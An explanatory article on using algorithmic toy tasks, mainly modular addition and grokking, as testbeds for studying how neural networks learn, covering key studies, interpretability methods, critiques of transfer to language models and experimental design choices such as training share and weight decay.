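# Algorithmic toy tasks as a testbed for neural network training

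## What an algorithmic toy task is

An algorithmic toy task is a small problem for a neural network whose examples all follow from one known rule. Researchers use such tasks to study how networks learn, because the rule lets them write out every possible example with its correct answer. The usual choice is modular addition, which works like ordinary addition except that the count starts again from zero at a fixed number, called the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with a modulus of 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 gives 1, the remainder after dividing 8 by 7.

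The whole task for a modulus of 7 fits into 49 cells:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 |
| 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | **5** | 6 | 0 | **1** |
| 3 | 3 | **4** | 5 | 6 | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | **6** | 0 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
| 5 | **5** | 6 | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | **0** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 |

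A researcher turns this table into an experiment by hiding some cells, here the fourteen in bold, and training a network on the other thirty-five. Training means presenting the visible sums repeatedly and adjusting the network's weights (its internal numbers) a little each time, so that its answers move towards the right ones. The researcher then tests the network on the hidden fourteen. Generalization means accuracy on examples outside the training set.

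The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves don't indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Replacing the numbers in the table with letters would not change the task. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares the exercise to solving a Sudoku.

A network that has stored thirty-five separate answers and a network that computes the sum give the same answers on the visible cells and differ only on the hidden ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that this test is unusually clean because the hidden cells are a random part of the same table, so a failure on them cannot come from test questions of a new kind. The test is also exact because every hidden cell can be checked, which is impossible with English sentences. For a modulus of 113, the table has 12,769 cells, few enough that Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting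 Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, could train on 30 percent of them and check all the rest.

### How a network handles one sum

Many of these experiments use small transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Hampton and colleagues present the sum 3 + 5 as three tokens: 3, 5 and an equals sign. A token is a single unit of a network's input, which is a number or a sign in a toy task and a word or part of a word in a language model. For each token, the network has an embedding, a list of numbers (128 in this case) that starts out random and is adjusted during training. More generally, a representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network uses to encode an input at any layer.

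From the embedding onwards, each token position carries a vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, which move information from one position to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which pass the vector at each position separately through simple units called neurons. In the example, the network gives its answer at the equals sign, whose embedding contains nothing about 3 or 5, so attention has to bring information about both numbers there. A last step turns the vector at that position into a score for each possible answer, and the scores into probabilities.

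Training lowers the loss, which for these tasks is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Training loss is the average over the visible cells, and test loss is the average over the hidden ones. Loss reflects changes that accuracy does not. In an example from Zhao, a network's probability for the right answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, but some wrong answer stays slightly more probable. Accuracy remains at zero, while the loss drops from about 4.6 to 0.8. When training loss keeps falling and test loss starts to rise, the network is overfitting, and engineers normally stop training at that point.

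Many runs add weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the effect on a task even simpler than addition. A network receives thirty ones and zeros and has to output whether the first three contain an odd number of ones. At first the network used all thirty digits to memorize its 1,200 training sequences. Weight decay then shrank the weights attached to the twenty-seven irrelevant digits, and test accuracy rose sharply as the last of these weights disappeared.

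A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights, and it can determine the outcome. Hampton and colleagues trained a plain one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 ten times, changing only the seed. Two of the ten exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the hidden cells within 50,000 passes through the training data.

### The 2022 grokking study

*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces the use of modular arithmetic in deep learning research to Power and colleagues, a team at OpenAI. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), two of them, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add any two numbers. At first, the models memorized the examples and failed on new ones. When the pair left some runs going for days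 instead of hours, they found that the models had learned to add. In the version in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. The team named the effect grokking, after Robert Heinlein's science-fiction word for understanding something completely.

Besides addition, the published study covers subtraction, division and several polynomials such as x² + y², all modulo 97, as well as a hybrid operation that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even. Modular division reverses multiplication. For example, 3 / 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Other tables come from S5, the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the operation performs one rearrangement after another. The network was a transformer with two layers, vectors of length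 128 and about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. It received each equation as five tokens. For each run, the team trained it on a random share of the equations and tested it on the rest.

The best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered nearly all training cells correctly in under 1,000 optimization steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights). Accuracy on the hidden cells barely moved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000, so stopping the run at the usual point would have missed the improvement. Test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000, then fell.

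That thousandfold gap is an extreme case. The authors switched weight decay off for this run to show how late generalization can begin, but they left it on in most of their other experiments. In a comparison on S5, weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed, relative to most of the other interventions they tried. The long delay was also typical only when the network trained on close to the smallest share of the data from which it could generalize within the step budget. With more data, the two accuracy curves stayed closer together.

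The team measured how the delay on S5 depends on the training share, using seven seeds per setting. Between 25 and 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point of training data raised the median time to 99 percent test accuracy by 40 to 50 percent, so going from 30 to 25 percent made the wait five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, fell as the data shrank. In ordinary supervised learning, less data lowers the final accuracy, but here the final accuracy stayed at 100 percent over a range of shares and training took longer instead.

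The network failed to learn the pattern in some tables. For x³ + xy² + y, it only memorized the visible cells and found no pattern within the training budget, even with 95 percent of the cells visible. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar operations where order matters, such as subtraction. The paper suggests that this may be partly due to the architecture, since a transformer can easily ignore the order of its inputs.

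They also found that the networks were large enough to memorize the training cells, and so did not have to learn a general rule. When they gave up to 1,000 training cells wrong answers, the networks still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, wrong answers included, and accuracy on the hidden cells fell only a little. Why the networks ever got past memorizing therefore needs an explanation.

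Power and colleagues proposed these data sets to study why networks with far more weights than training examples generalize in practice, although classical learning theory gives little reason to expect it. Memorization and generalization are easier to tell apart on small tables than on natural data, and a single graphics processor can repeat the experiments quickly. Earlier researchers had already trained networks on copying, sorting and long addition, but mostly with unlimited examples and a focus on longer inputs. Power and colleagues instead restricted the data. They believed that the effects they saw did not depend on the transformer architecture, and later work partly supports this. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* notes that researchers have since seen grokking in networks made only of MLP layers and in models that are not neural networks.

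### Numbers as angles

In the same study, the team plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. The numbers lay on a circle, and adding 8 to a number gave its neighbor on the circle. Later researchers took this observation much further.

Numbers that wrap around can be represented as angles on a circle. For a modulus *p*, the number *n* sits at *n*/*p* of a full turn. For example, the days of the week can be numbered from Monday as 1 to Sunday as 7, which is the same as 0. Wednesday is then at 3/7 of a turn, or about 154 degrees. Adding five days adds 5/7 of a turn, or about 257 degrees. The total is about 411 degrees, which is one full turn plus 1/7 of a turn, so the result is Monday. Adding angles does the wrapping automatically, although it looks like a special rule in the table. A network that adds in this way uses what researchers call the Clock algorithm.

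A network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and sine. For Wednesday these are about −0.90 and 0.43, the coordinates of its point on a circle of radius 1. Two directions in a representation that encode such a pair form a Fourier feature. Its period is the amount a number must increase before the feature repeats, which is 7 in the weekday example. A feature with period 10 puts 3, 13 and 23 at the same point, so it encodes the last digit of a number.

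The period can differ from the modulus and need not be a whole number. If the seven days go around the circle twice instead of once, each day advances by 2/7 of a turn and the period is 3.5. The days still occupy seven different points, in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The same arithmetic could explain the plot with steps of 8. If 97 numbers make twelve turns, the period is 97/12, a little over 8, so numbers that differ by 8 end up side by side.

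### Reading a network's state, and changing it

Finding a circle in a network leaves open whether the network calculates with it. Two techniques bear on this, and they answer different questions.

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher fits to read some quantity from a representation. If a probe recovers the cosine and sine of the first number on inputs it was not fitted to, the representation contains that angle. But a representation can contain a quantity that does not affect the output, so Zhao treats a successful probe only as a clue to the mechanism.

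Activation patching tests whether the network uses a representation found inside it. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, say 3 + 5 (answer 1, modulo 7) and 2 + 5 (answer 0), then repeats the second run with part of the internal state copied from the first. The copied part might be only the two directions that carry the suspected circle. If those directions matter for the answer, it should shift from 0 towards 1. To measure the shift, the researcher subtracts the score for 0 from the score for 1 in each run. If this difference is 6 in the first run, −6 in the second, and 3 after the copying, the patch has recovered 9 of the 12 points between the two original runs, or 75 percent.

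Patching can also mislead, because the network may hold the same information in a second place or the copied values may conflict with the rest of the state. The copied part may therefore not be the only cause even when the value is high, and may still be relevant when it is low. Zhao recommends combining patching with other interventions, including controls that copy unrelated parts.

### From the table to a language model

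In a toy task, the researcher knows the rule, can see every cell in the table of inputs and outputs, and can retrain the network in an afternoon. Researchers have none of these advantages with a language model. Its training text includes the word "Wednesday" many times, mostly in passages unrelated to counting days. Language models do arrange the weekdays in a circle, as networks trained on toy tasks can, but this similarity alone doesn't show whether they use the circle to add.

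Mikhail Belkin, a neural network theorist at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the tasks of today's networks. Results can fail to carry over even from one modular arithmetic task to another. Hampton and colleagues' fast training recipe generalized in all ten runs on multiplication modulo 113, but in only one of ten on subtraction with the same modulus and in none on addition modulo 59. For the addition runs, they had kept Fourier frequencies chosen for other moduli, which may be part of the reason. They write that transfer to language or vision needs to be evaluated separately.

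To show that a result on such a table applies to language models, researchers first need a question that a small table can settle. They also need to explain the trained network precisely enough to predict something about a language model's internal state. The prediction has to hold when the random seed or the operation changes. Researchers then have to test it in a language model by intervening on the model's internal state as well as observing it.

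## Choosing a question that a toy task can answer

Whether a toy task can answer a question depends on how much the answer assumes about other networks and data. Researchers draw four kinds of claims from toy tasks: that a behavior can occur at all, that it depends on one property of the data, that a given mechanism produces it, and that language models show it too.

One carefully checked run is enough to show that a behavior can occur. Power and colleagues' division run refutes the rule of thumb that further training is pointless once test loss rises, but it doesn't show how often such late generalization happens. A failed run is weaker evidence that a behavior can't occur, because another seed or a longer run might have succeeded.

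To show that the behavior depends on one property, a researcher needs a series of runs in which only that property changes, with several seeds for each value. Power and colleagues did this when they measured how the delay on S5 grows as the training share shrinks. Toy tasks suit such experiments because the researcher creates the data, but changing one property often changes another. If a network trains for the same number of steps on half as many cells, each cell appears twice as often. The researcher then has to hold either the number of steps or the number of repetitions constant, or run both versions.

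To support a claim about mechanism, a researcher has to describe an internal process precisely enough to predict what happens when part of it changes, then change that part and check the prediction. A successful probe is not enough, for the reasons given earlier. The researcher also has to show that the description explains the results better than the alternatives do, since two different processes can give the same answer for every input.

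A claim that a toy-task result transfers to language models needs measurements in a language model, and those measurements have to match what the researcher says has transferred. If a toy network and a language model make the same mistakes, the behavior has transferred, but the mechanisms may still differ. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how small transformers learn arithmetic, includes experiments on large language models, and its limitations statement describes them as qualitative validation that doesn't identify a mechanism.

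### The case for small settings

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the most general defense of simple settings in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, partly from settings simple enough to solve exactly. They compare these settings with the harmonic oscillator, a mass on an ideal spring. Physicists can calculate its motion completely and use it for intuition about many systems they cannot solve. In the same way, researchers should be able to learn from a solved network which phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic ones.

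One of their main examples is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession and does nothing else. The smallest version has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and turns an input *x* into *w*₁*w*₂*x*. Suppose the correct output is *sx*, for some fixed positive number *s*, and both weights start at the same small positive value. Write *u* for the product *w*₁*w*₂. If training lowers the squared error in very small steps, *u* changes at the rate

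d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

While *u* is close to zero, it grows slowly and the loss stays on a plateau. Growth then speeds up, and slows again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from 0.001, *u* reaches half its final value at time 3.45 if *s* is 1 and at time 1.90 if *s* is 2, so the network learns the stronger relationship first. With suitable data and starting weights, a large deep linear network splits into many independent pieces of this kind and learns them one after another. Simon and colleagues note that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

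A linear network cannot learn modular addition, however. It scores each possible answer by adding one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. Over the whole table, the right answers therefore have the same total score as the answers that are one too high, so the right answer cannot score higher in every cell. Modular addition needs a network that is nonlinear in its inputs as well as in its weights, and Simon and colleagues are more cautious about such networks. They list modular arithmetic among several nonlinear toy models that theorists have begun to solve, but say that each captures only part of how nonlinear networks learn, and no unified framework has emerged.

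They also expect their theory, once it exists, to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. This makes toy tasks weaker evidence for or against a general theory. A small network that violates a general law may be one of the expected exceptions, and a regularity that appears only in such networks may not belong to the general theory.

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. They say that closing the gap will take a long time, but that partial results already help. For example, one way of setting up networks lets engineers tune the learning rate, the size of each training step, on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. The experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce for this result uses ordinary text at every width, so it supports transfer from small networks to large ones, but not from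 artificial data to natural data.

Neel Nanda's defense is narrower. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the algorithms inside trained networks, and he worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. He presented the result as a proof of concept that people can understand what networks learn, since he recovered the algorithm from the weights without having predicted it or done anything to encourage it. The claim is only that this is possible for some network, so it holds even if addition doesn't resemble language. Pearce and colleagues at Google PAIR, who call modular addition the fruit fly of grokking, make a similarly limited case. They say that starting small helps to build intuition, although it is not yet clear how to apply the techniques to the largest models.

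### Objections to toy problems

*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (Davis, 2024) shows how a claim can go too far beyond its data. It reviews an experiment by Ye, Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu, who trained a transformer from scratch on word problems generated by a program. They made their own problems because language models may have seen the standard test problems during training, and because outsiders cannot retrain the most powerful models. But they presented their conclusions as findings about how language models reason through grade-school mathematics.

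Davis objects that the problems are nothing like grade-school mathematics. Most of the sentences are nonsense, such as one that sets the number of "each Cheese's Pineapple" equal to a sum of other quantities, and nearly all follow a single template. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7, and seven children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies in total. Numbers modulo 23 also have no ordering consistent with addition, which rules out ordinary questions about more and less. One standard problem that Davis quotes for comparison requires the reader to know that a woman who sells milk then has less milk and more money. Ye and colleagues had deliberately left out this kind of common sense.

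They had also called their data highly diverse and counted at least 7 billion solution templates for problems with 15 operations. Davis answers that this amounts to only a few choices per operation (he gives 3.9, though the fifteenth root of 7 billion is about 4.5). He estimates that more than 10⁵⁰ English sentences of 15 words are grammatical and make sense. A program can produce billions of different examples that are all of one type, so the number of examples is a poor measure of diversity.

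Davis lists seven claims and accepts one, that the trained network finds the shortest solution and almost always avoids unnecessary steps. He finds its 99 percent accuracy unsurprising, because arithmetic modulo 23 has only 1,587 different additions, subtractions and multiplications. The network also solved problems with 21 operations after training on problems with at most 15, but these differed from the training problems only in length. Ye and colleagues also reported that the network works out which quantities depend on which before it reads the question, and called this a skill beyond what the training data required. Davis replies that the network was learning to predict the next token, and that knowing the dependencies probably helps with that. He does not test this explanation, but one could retrain the network with a loss that counts only the solutions and see whether the skill still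 appears.

Davis anticipates the objection that he missed the point because the experiment was meant to be idealized. In that case, he answers, the researchers should have used bare equations modulo 23 and said so in the title, and he would not have written his critique. He grants that if this transformer can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too. That concession fits poorly with his harsher verdict that nothing can be learned from the experiment about how AI systems handle natural word problems. His criticism is strongest against the transfer claims. The existence claims mostly still hold, though he considers several of them uninteresting.

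Other critics accept the toy results but question the priority that researchers give them. Stephen Casper, writing as scasper, makes this case in a series of posts that began in February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. He argues that interpretability matters for safety mainly if it helps people find faults in systems with serious consequences, yet researchers keep explaining small networks on simple tasks. These explanations may succeed because a person can guess the algorithm, whereas people use neural networks for problems where nobody can write down the solution. He also asks researchers to explain why they chose a task, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether they tried several and reported the one that worked. He describes Nanda's explanation of modular addition as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt.

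Defenders reply that toy problems have often led to theories that later solved practical ones, and that insight into small mechanisms can have unforeseen uses. Casper finds this plausible, but thinks the work should eventually produce tools that compete with other engineering methods, and he saw no clear trend in that direction. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep theories of how models work, but it also urges researchers to analyze problems that matter instead of choosing only toy problems that show off a method.

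Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, take a position between the two sides. They class grokking as an edge case, a surprising effect with little evidence that it occurs in practical training, and argue that explaining it for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. But extreme cases can contradict general beliefs about how networks learn, so they are useful for testing broad theories. They cite work on grokking that drew attention to numerical instabilities in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and led to a more stable replacement. They also recommend preregistration, which means publishing a prediction before running the experiment. Their advice suggests that a proposed question is probably too narrow if no answer to it would change beliefs about ordinary training.

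In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team has since moved from ambitious reverse engineering to proxy tasks. These are measurable stand-ins for safety problems that the team can test on current models. The proof of concept still stands, since it concerned only whether a person could work out how at least one trained network operates. A one-layer network could not have shown whether full explanations of large models are useful enough to justify the effort.

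### Differences that can break transfer

A toy network differs from a language model in several ways besides size, and researchers can test the effect of many of these differences by changing the toy. If a finding disappears when one aspect of the toy is made more like language-model training, that aspect is a likely obstacle to transfer. If the finding holds, there is one less reason to doubt that it applies to language models, but that claim still needs its own test.

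**One task or many.** A network that only ever adds modulo 113 can devote all its weights to that operation, while a language model learns many tasks at once. To study this difference, one can train a single network on several operations and check whether it learns each as it would alone. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that the ability to handle longer inputs can transfer from one synthetic task to a related one, for example between addition and subtraction with reversed digits. In that pair, the transfer coincided with a growing overlap in the attention heads that the network used for the two tasks. The study covers only simple tasks with a definite solution path and offers no theory of when such transfer occurs.

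In a run of 50,000 passes, a toy network is trained on every example 50,000 times. Language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so whether they show delayed generalization is a separate question. A researcher can test the effect of repetition with a task that has too many examples to exhaust, such as adding two five-digit numbers, which form about ten billion pairs. Nanda trained small transformers on this task and found that performance still improved in sudden jumps when examples were plentiful, so the jumps in his experiments did not depend on repetition. The long gap between training and test accuracy appeared when he cut the training set to 700 examples and applied weight decay.

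Modular addition uses a fixed set of symbols. Each number has exactly one symbol, which appears about as often as the others and has no other use. In ordinary text, some words are far more common than others, and many have several meanings. To imitate ordinary text, a researcher could make some numbers a hundred times rarer than others, give some numbers two symbols, or use one symbol for two numbers that can be told apart only by context. A finding that a network arranges the numbers in a circle would be more convincing if the rare numbers also ended up in the right places.

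**No competing features.** A toy network only has to represent the inputs of one task. In a language model, the vector for "Wednesday" also has to carry grammar, style and whatever else helps to predict the next word, so features compete for space. Researchers study this competition in separate toy models of superposition, the storage of more features than a representation has dimensions. A simple way to study it with modular addition would be to add unrelated questions about the same symbols and narrow the residual stream step by step, to see at what width the Fourier features deteriorate.

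Regularization is any pressure towards simpler solutions, and the usual explicit form in these experiments is weight decay. A toy result may depend on a strength of weight decay, or a length of training, that nobody would choose for a language model. Repeating the experiment over a range of strengths, including zero, shows whether the result depends on weight decay. Power and colleagues' division run generalized without it, but a network may still find different mechanisms with and without weight decay, so the researcher has to examine the trained networks as well as their accuracy curves.

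### What different tasks isolate

The choice of task decides which of these variations are possible.

| Task | What the researcher knows in advance | What it isolates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | The full table and one exact method, adding angles | The change from stored answers to a rule | Fresh data, and any choice between rules |
| Other group operations, such as S5 | The full table, in which order can matter | Whether a finding is specific to addition | Fresh data |
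| Sparse parity | Which few inputs determine the answer | How a network discards irrelevant inputs | Numbers with neighbors, and so any natural circle |
| *z* = *ax* + *by* mod *p* | Every table, and how the tables are related | Whether a network can infer a rule it never trained on | Rules that are not linear |

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third, in which every combination can be undone. Addition modulo 113 is one example, and the rearrangements in S5 are another. Two turns around the same circle give the same result in either order, but two rearrangements of five objects often do not, so a network cannot solve S5 by adding angles alone. If an effect such as a long delay before generalization appears on both tables, the Clock algorithm cannot be its general cause.

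In the sparse parity task that Pearce and colleagues used, three of the thirty binary digits are relevant. Thirty digits allow more than a billion different inputs, so a researcher can either reuse a small training set or draw new examples at every step. Modular addition with a modulus of 113 does not allow new examples at every step, because a single pass uses up the whole table. However, sparse parity has no analogue of neighboring numbers, so it would be useless for studying why weekdays form a circle.

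### Varying the number of tasks

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) varies how many tasks a network trains on, using the family *z* = *ax* + *by*, mainly with a modulus of 29. Each choice of *a* and *b* from 0 to 28 defines one task, so there are 841 tasks, each with a table of 841 cells. Addition is the task with *a* = *b* = 1. Subtraction has *a* = 1 and *b* = 28, because 28 acts as −1 when the modulus is 29.

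The transformer reads up to 32 solved examples from one task, each consisting of *x*, *y* and *z*, and has to predict every *z* from what comes before it. It never receives *a* and *b*, so on an unfamiliar task it must work out the rule from the examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it also lets a language model follow a new pattern in a prompt.

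He and colleagues hid some tasks completely, and hid the same share of cells in every table. They could then ask separately whether a network handles new cells and whether it handles new tasks. With six layers, they found four outcomes:

- The network succeeds only on training cells of training tasks.
- It also succeeds on hidden cells, but only for training tasks.
- It succeeds on new tasks, but only for pairs of *x* and *y* that it met in training.
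- It succeeds on new tasks and on hidden cells.

The outcome depended on the share of visible cells and, especially for new tasks, on the number of training tasks. The six-layer network began to solve unseen tasks when it was trained on 256 tasks, about 30 percent of the family. As this ability appeared, accuracy on the training tasks fell. The team proposes that a network trained on few tasks memorizes them and uses the examples to identify the current one, but has to calculate the rule from the examples once there are too many tasks to store.

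Depth changed the result near the boundary. At 256 tasks, the six-layer network gained the ability to solve new tasks and then lost it with further training, while a four-layer network kept it to the end. The team attributes the six-layer network's loss to competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a computation), in which the network's larger capacity favors memorizing. A two-layer network, the shallowest that could solve new tasks at all, needed more than 256 tasks to do so. It also went straight from memorizing to solving new tasks, without first generalizing on the old ones.

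He and colleagues also identified two methods that the networks appear to use. In one, which they call ratio matching, the network scales a solved example. Suppose the task is *z* = 2*x* + 3*y* and the input contains the example *x* = 1, *y* = 2, *z* = 8. To answer for *x* = 3 and *y* = 6, which are both three times as large, the network can multiply 8 by 3 to get the correct answer, 24. With this method, one example covers only 29 of the 841 possible questions, and each further example with a new ratio adds 28.

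The other method, modular regression, combines examples. Suppose the input also contains *x* = 1, *y* = 1, *z* = 5, and the question is *x* = 4, *y* = 7. These values are three times the first example plus the second, so *z* is 3 × 8 + 5 = 29, which is 0 modulo 29. Two examples with different ratios are enough to answer every question in the table. The evidence for the two methods comes partly from which questions the networks got wrong. With one example, both the two-layer and the four-layer network solved the questions that ratio matching can answer and failed on the others. With about ten examples, the four-layer network was almost always right, even where ratio matching fails, while the two-layer network still followed ratio matching.

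The team found a structure inside the networks that suits multiplication. Modulo 29, every number except 0 is a power of 27. For example, 27² is 4 and 27³ is 21, so multiplying 27 by 4 means adding the exponents 1 and 2. An attention head in the two-layer network arranged pairs of numbers by these exponents, in 28 small circles placed around a large one. The pattern was much less regular in networks trained on too few tasks to solve new ones. These findings are consistent with the proposed methods, but the evidence is correlational. The team also says it does not yet understand what every component in the deeper networks does.

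The experiment is strong but incomplete evidence that the number of tasks matters. The map of the four outcomes shows the best of three seeds, with training stopped early, so it reflects what the networks can do more than what they usually do. The transition also depends on carefully arranged data. The researchers chose the training tasks in structured groups of four, gave every task an equal share of each batch (the set of sequences used in one training step) and used the same inputs for all tasks. When they drew the batches at random instead, the networks learned none of the tasks.

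Each batch of 1,024 sequences is divided equally among the tasks, so each task gets eight sequences per step when there are 128 tasks and four when there are 256. Over the standard 200,000 steps, doubling the number of tasks also halves the training on each one, which could by itself make memorizing harder. The six-layer network went back to memorizing when it was trained for longer on 256 tasks, which fits this explanation as well as it fits the team's. Runs that give each task the same total number of sequences, regardless of the number of tasks, would distinguish the two explanations.

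## Building the data and the training run

Once a researcher has chosen a toy task, any of four remaining decisions can determine whether the network generalizes at all: how much of the table to show it, how large to make its starting weights, which loss to lower, and how precisely the computer stores numbers. Several later studies start from the set-up in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a transformer on addition modulo 113.

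| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Full table | 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs |
| Training set | 30 percent, about 3,830 pairs |
| Test set | The remaining 8,939 or so |
| Input | Three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign |
| Network | One layer, vectors of length 128, four attention heads of size 32, 512 MLP neurons |
| Optimizer | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1 |
| Batch | The whole training set at every step |
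| Length | 40,000 epochs |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Because this network processes every training pair before each weight update, one epoch is also one step. The optimizer uses the loss to adjust the weights. AdamW is an optimizer that adapts the size of the adjustment to each weight and applies weight decay separately. With the dimensions in the table, the network has about 227,000 weights, or 59 per training pair, which gives it ample capacity to memorize the training pairs.

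Guessing at random among the 113 possible answers is correct about 0.9 percent of the time. A network that assigns every answer the same probability has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, so a test loss above 4.7 is worse than guessing. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks, each with a different random seed. All five had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Test accuracy approached 100 percent after around 10,000 epochs, though the timing varied with the seed. The trained networks add using angles, as in the Clock algorithm.

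### Training share and modulus

The share of the table used for training determines how much evidence the network gets for the rule and how much it would have to memorize without it. At 10 or 20 percent, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. At 30 to 50 percent they generalized late, though sooner with more data. At 60 percent or more, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay to study. Observing grokking therefore requires a training share within a limited range.

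The modulus determines both the number of possible answers and the size of the table. Training on 30 percent of the table means 843 pairs for a modulus of 53 and about 48,240 for a modulus of 401. Networks with a modulus of 109 behaved like those with 113. Networks with a modulus of 53 generalized at a weight decay of 5 but never at 1. The team suspects that such a small table is so easy to memorize that only stronger weight decay makes networks favor the general rule.

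With a modulus of 401, the networks generalized immediately, regardless of weight decay. The team then trained three networks at each of several smaller training shares. The networks still generalized immediately at 20 percent, but never did at 10 or 5 percent. Ten percent of this table is about 16,080 pairs, more than the entire table for modulus 113, so the number of examples alone doesn't determine whether a network generalizes.

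### Mirror pairs and random tables

Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a random split puts the answers to some test cells in the training set. In the addition table modulo 113, 113 cells add a number to itself. The other 12,656 form 6,328 mirror pairs, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. If 30 percent of the cells are in the training set, about 2,660 of the 8,939 test cells have their mirror image there. A network can therefore score about 30 percent on the test set, more than thirty times the chance level, just by memorizing the training cells and ignoring the order of the two numbers.

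A training share of 30 percent also understates how much information such a network gets, because about half of the 6,441 distinct sums appear in the training set in at least one order. This leak cannot explain test accuracy close to 100 percent, because most test cells have no mirror image in the training set. But it can distort accuracy at intermediate stages and make the smallest workable training share look lower than it is.

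To remove the leak, the researcher lists the 6,441 unordered pairs, draws 30 percent of them (about 1,930), and puts both orders of each into the training set. The training set still has about 3,830 cells, but they now cover 1,930 distinct unordered pairs instead of about 3,260. This makes the task harder, so a training share that was large enough under a random split may now be too small. The researcher can raise the share to about 51 percent to restore the number of distinct pairs, or keep the random split and report test accuracy separately for cells with and without a mirror image in the training set.

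Other leaks are harder to foresee, but a table of random answers helps to find them. The researcher fills all 12,769 cells with random numbers from 0 to 112 and runs the same code. The network can memorize the training cells, but they contain no information about the test cells. It should get about 79 of the 8,939 test cells right by chance, and the count will rarely differ from that by more than 18. A test accuracy of 2 percent would therefore reveal a fault, such as test cells in the training data. To isolate the mirror leak, the researcher can make the random table symmetric, with the same answer for both orders of the inputs, so that the symmetry is the only pattern to learn.

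Yuxi Liu (2023), in *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, ran the random-table control on a network with one hidden layer. The network memorized the table but did not generalize. Liu then plotted its weights and neuron activity using the same methods that had revealed regular waves in a network trained on addition. The plots showed only noise, as did those of an untrained network. The control therefore also guards against mistaking patterns created by the analysis for patterns the network learned.

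### Weight decay and the size of the weights

A network's weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, measures how large its weights are overall. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) examined how training and test loss depend on this norm. They trained the network while rescaling its weights to a fixed norm after every step. Repeating this for many norms gives a curve of each loss against the norm.

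Training loss is roughly L-shaped: it is high at small norms, then falls close to zero and stays there as the norm grows. Test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm. Above that norm, a network can fit the training data in many ways that generalize badly. The team attributes grokking to this mismatch between the curves.

On their account, a network whose weights are too large quickly finds one of the poor solutions nearby. The training loss is then almost flat, and weight decay is the main influence left. It shrinks the norm exponentially, from its value *w*₀ towards the best value *w*c, which takes a time of about

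ln(*w*₀/*w*c) / *γ*,

where *γ* is the strength of weight decay. Halving *γ* doubles the wait, and without weight decay or some other pressure the network stays where it is. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, AdamW removes 0.1 percent of each weight per step, so a weight that receives no other adjustment halves in about 690 steps. At a tenth of the weight decay, it would take about 6,900.

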